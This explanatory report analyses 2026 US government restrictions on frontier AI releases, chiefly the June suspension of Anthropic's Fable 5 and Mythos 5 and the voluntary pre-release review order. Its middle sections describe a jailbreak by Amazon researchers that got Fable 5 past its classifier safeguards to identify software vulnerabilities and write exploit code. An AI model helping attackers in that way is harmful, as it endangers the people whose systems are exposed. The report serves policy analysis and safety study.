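# Government Limits on Frontier AI Releases After Safety Warnings, and the Criticism That Safety Advocacy Slowed AI Progress

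## The claim and the terms needed to test it

In 2026 the United States government began to limit who could use the most capable new artificial intelligence (AI) models and when companies could release them. Some of the companies had warned that such models could cause serious harm, chiefly by helping attackers break into computer systems. In June an export control order led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to switch off two of its newest models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Chatham House, in *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), observed that Washington was now regulating powerful AI in a way it had earlier indicated it would not.

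Critics argue that warnings about AI's dangers prompted the restrictions and that the restrictions slowed AI progress. Defenders reply that some releases should wait, or that an improvised process, not caution, did the damage. Anthropic has faced this kind of criticism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company's work on risk and regulation "gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". Regulatory capture here means established firms shaping rules to hinder their competitors.

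### Training, release and availability

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer first pretrains it, using computers to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, against a huge body of data. Further training then shapes how the model behaves. After this training, the developer decides whether to keep the model for its own staff (internal deployment), sell access over the internet, or publish the weights for anyone to download. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it.

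Press coverage often blurs these steps. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described a training delay under a headline about a release, and Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote of a pause in releasing the latest model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, distinguished training from release and noted that customers could still use every current model. Part of the confusion arises because Amodei also disclosed other kinds of delay in the essay. In a passage that Johnson quotes, he wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of some new models until its filters against misuse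 improved, and had restricted its employees' use of another model while it strengthened monitoring.

Availability is what users can access today, and progress is how fast the best existing models improve. A pretraining delay can slow progress without affecting availability, while a ban on sales can make models unavailable even as labs continue to improve them.

Staged release falls between full release and none: a developer gives a model first to a few chosen users and later to the public. The term's meaning has shifted slightly since Solaiman et al. (2019), in *Release strategies and the social impacts of language models*, used it for leaving time between releases of successively larger versions so that researchers could weigh the risks and benefits at each size. In April 2026, Anthropic instead staged Claude Mythos Preview by user, giving the full model to about 50 companies and no version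 to the public. A precautionary release decision is a developer's decision to hold a model back because of a harm that is possible but not yet shown.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. They can be the only difference between a public model and a restricted one. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Mythos 5 is a version of the public model Fable 5 without the strict safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations.

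A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. It can be narrow, unlocking a single behaviour, or universal, unlocking a whole class of them. Anthropic has said that probably no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so it tries to keep them narrow or hard to find and uses monitoring to catch successful ones. If a regulator recalled models over any narrow jailbreak, perhaps no current model could meet the standard, but waiting for a universal jailbreak would mean accepting some misuse in the meantime.

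### How a government can act

A government order binds the company that receives it. The June 2026 directive was an export control, a legal limit on sending goods, software or technology abroad or giving them to foreign nationals. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of government measures, classifies it as an export ban. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, described it as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

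A request has no legal force, but a company that needs the government's goodwill may comply anyway. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reportedly limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. In a review, officials or their experts test a model before its public release. The US set up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to do this. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked developers to voluntarily submit models 30 days before release. Review becomes a licensing regime only if the government can refuse permission to release a model.

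Lawsuits mostly come after release, but a government that sues over past harm may still delay the next model, because the developer's lawyers will want more testing first. Developers can also sue, as Anthropic did when the Department of War labelled it a supply-chain risk. A government may also accept promises from developers. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

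A government order has a text and a date, but a request may be only a telephone call, so a count of published orders will understate how often officials intervened.

### The four links

A safety warning, for present purposes, is a public or private statement, by a developer or an outsider, that a model or its successors could cause serious harm. The criticism then has four links:

1. A warning leads to an intervention, meaning a government order or request that limits who may use a model or when it may be released.
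2. The intervention reduces availability.
3. Reduced availability slows progress.
4. The loss exceeds the harm avoided.

The full criticism requires all four links to hold. If each link has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 41 percent (0.8⁴).

Whether warnings cause interventions depends on why officials acted. They may respond to a developer's warning, their own tests, a competitor's report or an existing quarrel, and the order of events does not show which of these motivated them. In the June case, the Center for AI Safety cites reports that a jailbreak found by Amazon researchers prompted the directive. It adds that Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous for the public, which made a government reaction to a jailbreak easier to foresee. Testimony, internal documents and the treatment of developers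 who gave no comparable warning could help show whether a warning led to an intervention.

An intervention can also barely change availability. A 30-day review doesn't delay users' access if the company would have spent those 30 days testing anyway. An order can also cut off more people than it covers. The June directive barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic cut off everyone to comply. The useful evidence for measuring lost access is legal texts, dates of access, and whether users had a comparable model to switch to.

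The claim assumes that making models less available slows progress, and this step is the easiest to take for granted. Chatham House argues that restrictions imposed just before release do not slow frontier development. That is persuasive for the restricted model, which already exists, but less so for its successors, because sales help pay for the next training run and outside researchers use released models in their own work. Anthropic has reported that AI performs a growing share of its research tasks, so restricting use by a developer's own staff could slow progress more than banning sales. The June directive did this for Anthropic's foreign employees. Measurements of model capability over time can test whether restrictions slow progress if they are fine enough to detect an interruption of a few weeks. Rao (2026) argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that slower, smoother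 development ultimately produces faster progress.

The last link is a comparison of sizes. Let L be the value lost through a restriction, D the damage a serious incident would do, and p₀ and p₁ the chances of that incident without and with the restriction. The critics are right on this link if

L > (p₀ − p₁) × D.

In a hypothetical case, a restriction cuts the chance of a $100 billion incident from 1.0 percent (p₀) to 0.9 percent (p₁). This reduces the expected harm by $100 million, so the restriction is not worthwhile if it causes losses greater than that. An incident that never happened leaves no record, so estimates of p₀ and p₁ have to come from technical tests, incidents with other AI models, economic models, and the experience of other regulated industries.

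Part of the criticism may hold even if one step in its causal argument is false. If warnings did not cause the interventions, the restrictions may still have done harm, but the blame would fall on officials rather than safety advocates. If progress never slowed, critics can still point to the weeks in which people who defend computer networks went without a useful tool.

Some safety advocates want AI progress to slow. Amodei called for this in a September essay and again in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which describes a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry regulate itself and noted that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX had responded favourably to the September proposal. Critics agree with people who hold Amodei's view that caution slows AI, but dispute whether the benefits justify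 the delay.

### The criticism before 2026

The complaint began with a company's decision, with no government involved. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generates text, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive language at scale. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that academic language researchers reacted mostly negatively, saying that the model was nothing special and that the secrecy was a bid for media hype. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* disagreed, citing a test of predicting words from a long passage, on which GPT-2 had a perplexity (a measure of error, where lower is better) of 8.6, against 99 for the previous best system.

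Howard could not decide whether withholding the model was right. He estimated that another organisation would need at least a couple of months and roughly $50,000 to $100,000 to train a copy. Withholding the model therefore gave people some time to prepare, but it shut out small organisations and did not stop a foreign state with a disinformation budget from building its own. His estimate of how easily others could copy the model proved sound. OpenAI released versions with 124 million, 355 million and 774 million parameters over six months, and by the end of that time it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI's caution had made GPT-2 less available but had not visibly slowed the field.

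In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The letter gathered more than 31,000 signatures. Because it concerned training, it aimed to slow progress directly rather than by limiting the availability of models.

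California nearly wrote such concerns into law in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of large models, and the firms supplying their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the state assembly passed it by 41 votes to 9 and that the Chamber of Commerce urged a veto. Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) objected in his veto message of 29 September that the bill singled out models by size and cost, missed smaller ones that might be as dangerous, and risked "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public. But he also wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Because the bill never took effect, its predicted harm to innovation was never tested.

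The criticism became the US government's position in February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported for the Associated Press that he also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of precautionary regulation. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, quotes Vance's qualification that not all concerns about safety "go out the window".

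Other officials went further. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". In June 2025 the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI. Within a year it was restricting models. The column, whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, attributes this change to what Mythos could do.

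### Timeline, April to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations | Chatham House |
| May | White House opposes wider access to Mythos; Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to give the government early access to their models | Platformer |
| 2 June | Executive order asks for voluntary testing 30 days before release | Chatham House |
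| 4 June | Anthropic calls for an option to slow or pause frontier development | Center for AI Safety |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | Center for AI Safety |
| 12 June | Export control directive; Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers | Anthropic |
| 26 June | Government allows Mythos 5 for selected US companies and agencies | Chatham House |
| Late June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request | Chatham House |
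| 30 June | Commerce Department revokes the directive | Digital Policy Alert |
| 1 July | Fable 5 is available to the public again | Chatham House |
| 12–13 September | Amodei publishes the first essay calling for slower development | Karpf |
| 29 September | AI leaders meet President Trump at the White House; six companies join the voluntary accord | Basu; Mascellino |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model | Nolan |
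| 3 December | Pretraining still set for January; current Claude models remain available | Rojas |

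## The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension of June 2026

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), an article in Fortune magazine, reconstructs the June suspension from interviews with more than half a dozen people on various sides. It describes the suspension as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The story starts two months earlier, with the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview.

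### The April warning and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026), writing that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities", which are flaws in a program that an attacker can use. The company expected these abilities to spread soon, possibly to people not committed to using them safely, and wrote that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

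To support the warning, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, mostly without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Maintainers had patched the flaws in all three projects by the time Anthropic described them.

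A tool that finds software flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders, so Anthropic started Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. The company gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Amazon's cloud business, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic intended to sell models of that class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, so its April warning was not a promise to keep them off the market.

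By 2 June the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. The expansion caused trouble with the government. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the Washington Post, report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Some news accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

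The White House told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this matter, about two weeks before the June order. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had cut off the telecommunications firm without being threatened. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, some officials wanted export controls before anyone had reported a jailbreak to them.

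### Fable 5 and the Amazon report

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 would not answer certain questions about cybersecurity and biology. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic would pass those questions to an older model, Opus 4.8.

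The blocking relied largely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and stop those that look harmful. In its account of the episode, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that it sets classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent. It calls this over-blocking a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A user who gets past a classifier may therefore reach only harmless material. Anthropic and the government later disagreed about whether the Amazon researchers had done more than that.

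Before the launch, Anthropic doubled the staff working on these safeguards. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped test them, and the testing took thousands of hours in total.

People on Anthropic's side have given two versions of how the government responded to the launch plan. One source told Axios that the company had notified the government several times and that nobody objected. Anthropic claimed "explicit approval", and a person close to it told Reuters the same. Not objecting is weaker than approving, and would have left officials freer to change their minds. In both versions, officials knew the release was coming and allowed it. Officials complained that the company had failed to honour the 2 June executive order on voluntary testing.

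The jailbreak came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and was a Glasswing partner. Its researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that the model's safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. Amazon told Anthropic promptly, according to Herrera and Nolan.

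Accounts conflict on how the finding reached the White House. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call that officials had scheduled about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. But a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback.

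Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning to raise concerns. It did not name them, so it is hard to know whether they had found anything independently or were reacting to Amazon's discovery.

### Friday 12 June

By Friday morning, top White House officials were involved. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico report that relies mainly on unnamed officials, describes a meeting that included Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross and the chief of staff Susie Wiles. Afterwards the officials tried to reach Amodei. A person close to Anthropic said that the first request came at around noon, that Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes, and that the company had offered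 other senior leaders in the meantime.

An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 pm Eastern time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details.

Amodei took part in three calls with about half a dozen senior officials in varying combinations, including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He assumed there had been a misunderstanding and argued that the bypass was specific and much less serious than a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards. The officials had shown Amazon's findings to the NSA and felt they had "proof". They urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with the government on a fix. Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing it, and at one point Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

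Lutnick then telephoned Amodei at President Trump's direction to tell him that a letter was coming, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. It required the company to get a Commerce Department licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, wherever that person was.

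Two news agencies obtained copies of Lutnick's letter. Bloomberg's report, published by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), noted that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions beyond citing export laws. Reuters, whose story ran in the Miami Herald as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, found a general reason in the letter, which was officials' fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Both reports are consistent with Anthropic's complaint that the letter contained no specifics. Lutnick named a type of user that worried him but did not explain what the jailbreak let such a user do. Export control specialists also doubted that the law he cited applied to a service that customers use remotely.

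The order was about foreigners, but it led to a shutdown for everybody because of an export rule called "deemed export". Under this doctrine, the government treats giving a model to a foreign national inside the United States as equivalent to sending it abroad. To comply, Anthropic would have had to block users in other countries and also know the nationality of every user in America, which it had no reliable way to check in real time. The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. By about 10 pm, a little over three days after Fable 5 became public, the company had switched off both models for all users.

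The US official's account suggests that the order's effect was intended, not the result of bad drafting. After reading the letter, Amodei realised that the models would have to go offline. He called Lutnick back, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an early commentary, had already argued that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for Americans too and was using export controls as the available tool.

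Officials were less consistent about what would end the shutdown. One told Axios, as quoted by Transformer, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Others wanted Anthropic to repair the safeguards. The company therefore could not be sure that fixing the jailbreak would bring its models back.

### Did Anthropic refuse?

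David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who still advised the administration, published his account on X the day after the order. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarises it. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and officials reluctantly imposed the export control. Sacks denied any connection with Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. He wrote that "the ball is in Anthropic's court" and that the administration wanted Fable 5 back in general release as soon as possible.

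Anthropic's statement, published on the evening of the order, did not mention the calls or any request to withdraw the models voluntarily. The company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said it had since reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order, and that other public models could do what the report showed. It objected to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a finding. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

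People on both sides added details anonymously, and the two versions conflict on several points.

| Disputed point | Government side | Anthropic side |
|---|---|---|
| Whether officials asked for a voluntary withdrawal | The order was a last resort after "begging them for hours" (Cai and Haslett) | Officials never asked; they declared a 90-minute deadline (Cai and Haslett) |
| How Amodei answered | He refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Nolan) | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue (Axios) |
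| What evidence officials had and shared | The NSA had looked at Amazon's findings, and officials felt they had "proof" (Cai and Haslett) | Officials gave only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak (Anthropic) |
| Why Amodei was hard to reach | He was at a wellness retreat (Cai and Haslett) | That is "absolutely false" (Cai and Haslett) |

The timing partly reconciles the accounts in the first row. A 90-minute ultimatum given at 1 pm would have expired at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the letter came. The afternoon was long enough for both the ultimatum and several hours of argument, so each side may be describing a different part of it. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours "early Friday" trying to persuade the company. That is harder to reconcile with the Politico account, in which officials met among themselves in the morning and went looking for Amodei at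 about noon, unless they were talking to other people at Anthropic first.

The accounts in the second row differ less than they seem to. Nobody disputes that Anthropic kept both models running until the letter arrived. In Politico's description, Amodei asked for time and information and promised nothing. An official who thought the danger was immediate could reasonably have taken that as a refusal. Amodei thought the danger was small, and from his position it was a request to see the evidence first. Sacks's version is also weaker because it may be second-hand, as Cai and Haslett do not name him among the people on the calls.

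Officials resented Anthropic's attitude as well as its answer. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if the company had "moved to fix or pause access" and not dismissed the finding as isolated. Another official, speaking to Fox Business, accused the company of "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Some officials had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to those of a nuclear bomb, and were baffled that he would not switch it off.

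Sacks left out another reported reason for the government's action, at least in the published summaries of his post. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Nolan notes that it was unclear how they came to suspect this or what evidence supported it. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company. The suspicion would help explain the urgency and Lutnick's reference to military intelligence, but we can't rely on it much without the evidence.

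### Who lost access

Ordinary customers lost access to Fable 5 but kept every other Claude model, including Opus 4.8. Anthropic's figure of hundreds of millions is the number of people who had access to the model, and few of them can have come to depend on it in three days. For most of them, the suspension only interrupted their use of a better product.

For two weeks, the order barred Anthropic's foreign staff, whom it named explicitly, from using the company's two newest models. American citizens on the staff faced no such ban. Axios reported that many of the company's foreign-born workers needed the models for their jobs.

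Allied governments lost access too. According to Chatham House, Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost it within days. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* adds that many close allies were already relying on Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. The order also covered staff of foreign AI safety institutes, so it shut out the British institute that had helped test Fable 5 before its launch.

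Exactly how much protection the allies lost is unclear because most reports use "Mythos" for both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. The order covered only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said its other models would stay available, apparently including Mythos Preview. An organisation that had been using Mythos Preview since April may have been able to continue, but one that had just moved to Mythos 5 or was waiting for its first access could not.

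Foreign politicians were more concerned about the precedent. Nolan reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, argued that a nation dependent on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". At the G7 summit in France on 17 June, with Trump present, Amodei asked the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation.

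On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions. Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* reports that the number of signatories later passed 100 and quotes their objection that the order "has taken the best models away from defenders". They also argued that Mythos-class models are not uniquely good at finding vulnerabilities.

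Each of those two arguments tends to weaken the other. If other models find flaws about as well, the order did little for security, but defenders also had adequate substitutes and lost less. If Mythos 5 was much better, defenders lost a great deal, but officials had more reason to worry about a jailbreak. Both arguments could still hold if the models differ little on the simple flaws in Amazon's report and a lot on harder ones. The loss to defenders would then be real, even though the jailbreak exposed nothing that other models couldn't do about as well.

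### The return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and they met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026) reported that the government still believed users could disable some of Fable 5's guardrails and reach the stronger abilities of Mythos, while Anthropic continued to call the concern overblown. By Tuesday, Herrera and Nolan write, the two sides had reached an impasse.

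Part of the difficulty was the standard the repair had to meet. According to press accounts, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic and many security experts thought were impossible. The two sides needed to agree on what counted as an acceptable jailbreak. On 18 June, Politico reported that they were working on a deal to restore the models. The deal would include a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak posed a serious danger.

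The work involved many parts of the government, including the NSA, the Treasury, the White House science office and CAISI. Anthropic at first hoped to show that it had already dealt with the problem, according to the US official who spoke to Axios, but CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate and it had to make more. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, went through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists. One source said the government held scores of meetings and involved far more agencies than a single technical issue would normally require.

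Anthropic also had commercial reasons to settle. It had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed confidentially to go public. Investors would be wary of a company whose main products the government could suspend in an afternoon.

On 26 June Lutnick partially restored access to Mythos 5. In a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use the model. An annex listed more than 100 US companies and government agencies. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use the model without a licence.

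The letter did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. This was probably because approved users need fewer safeguards. The government could choose who used Mythos 5, but it had to rely on filters to stop strangers from misusing Fable 5. Lutnick also relaxed the nationality rule for employees of approved organisations, which suggests that by then he cared more about which institution had the model than about the nationality of its users.

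Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

Four days later, on 30 June, the government lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide through Anthropic's own services on 1 July, after about 19 days offline. Access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds was to follow. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to extend Mythos 5 access to foreign Glasswing partners.

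### What Anthropic changed and promised

The technical change was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic wrote that the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic also stated that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", though only Anthropic has described CAISI's verdict in those words. This seems to conflict with the official's account, in which CAISI found the first repairs inadequate. The two accounts could both be true if the safeguards were strong in general but weak against the particular technique.

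Anthropic's promises about future models may matter more. When a model substantially advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, the company will give selected government partners expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, so that they can run their own tests before broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them. This extends an existing practice, since Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years and had let them examine Fable 5 before its launch.

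Anthropic also promised to notify the government quickly when it finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, and to hand over the new safeguards for independent testing. It will share its reports on attackers before publishing them. It is setting up teams to work on government priorities in AI security and will set aside computing power for government testing and research. These commitments require staff and equipment, though Anthropic did not say how much.

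To avoid another argument over whether a jailbreak is serious, Anthropic began drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can already do;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people can find or obtain it.

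For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic committed to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. A system like this would have given Amodei and Bessent more definite terms for their argument on 12 June. It would not have settled who was right, because their disagreement was about the first criterion.

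Anthropic set no length for the early access period and did not explain what it would do if the government's testers objected to a release. It asked for a law that would apply the same rules to every frontier developer. An administration official had already told Axios on 13 June that any model at the level of Mythos or above, from any company, would have to go through the government first.

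## Voluntary review and government requests: GPT-5.6 and after

The official's demand that every Mythos-level model go through the government first was hard to reconcile with an executive order President Trump had signed 11 days earlier, which asked for a voluntary review. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 in late June was the first real test of how voluntary the review was in practice.

### The order of 2 June

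*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in full in the Federal Register, is mostly about defending computer systems. Trump gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening government networks. He told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. He also wanted officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defence, including the most capable models where appropriate. So he meant to widen access to some powerful models as well as to check them first.

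The third section, which contains the review, gives the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to set up two things. The first is a classified set of benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

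The other is a voluntary framework that agencies design with developers. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government then work together to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

The 30 days are a maximum, and in the order they come before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Press accounts usually describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so a developer could spend 30 days with the government and another 30 with partners, and the public would wait 60 days without anyone violating the order. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a client memorandum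 by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues from the law firm Skadden, reads the sequence the same way and advises customers to prepare for possible delays.

Trump also specified that the section could not be read as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies can still use powers they already have under other laws, which a later clause expressly preserves. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department required a licence for Anthropic's two models under export law. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer who believed that voluntary review had become compulsory could not sue under the order alone.

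Lawyers noticed early that a voluntary scheme could still put pressure on companies. Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but pointed to the "significant institutional architecture" it builds, including the NSA's benchmarks. Levi and colleagues noted that the order contains no penalty for staying out, but warned that companies that stayed out might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners.

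### The draft Trump rejected

The administration began testing models before there was an order. In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change from the earlier policy of rapid innovation without guardrails.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a memo by the lobbying firm BGR, attributes the rejection to concerns that David Sacks reportedly raised. Trump signed the final version privately 12 days later.

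The review window shrank from 90 days in an early draft to 30, much closer to what some companies wanted. Times of Oman's *White House to issue an executive order on govt review* (2026), relaying a CNN report from the day of the planned signing, says one draft set the window at 90 days and some companies wanted about 14. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, also gives 90 days for the "original draft".

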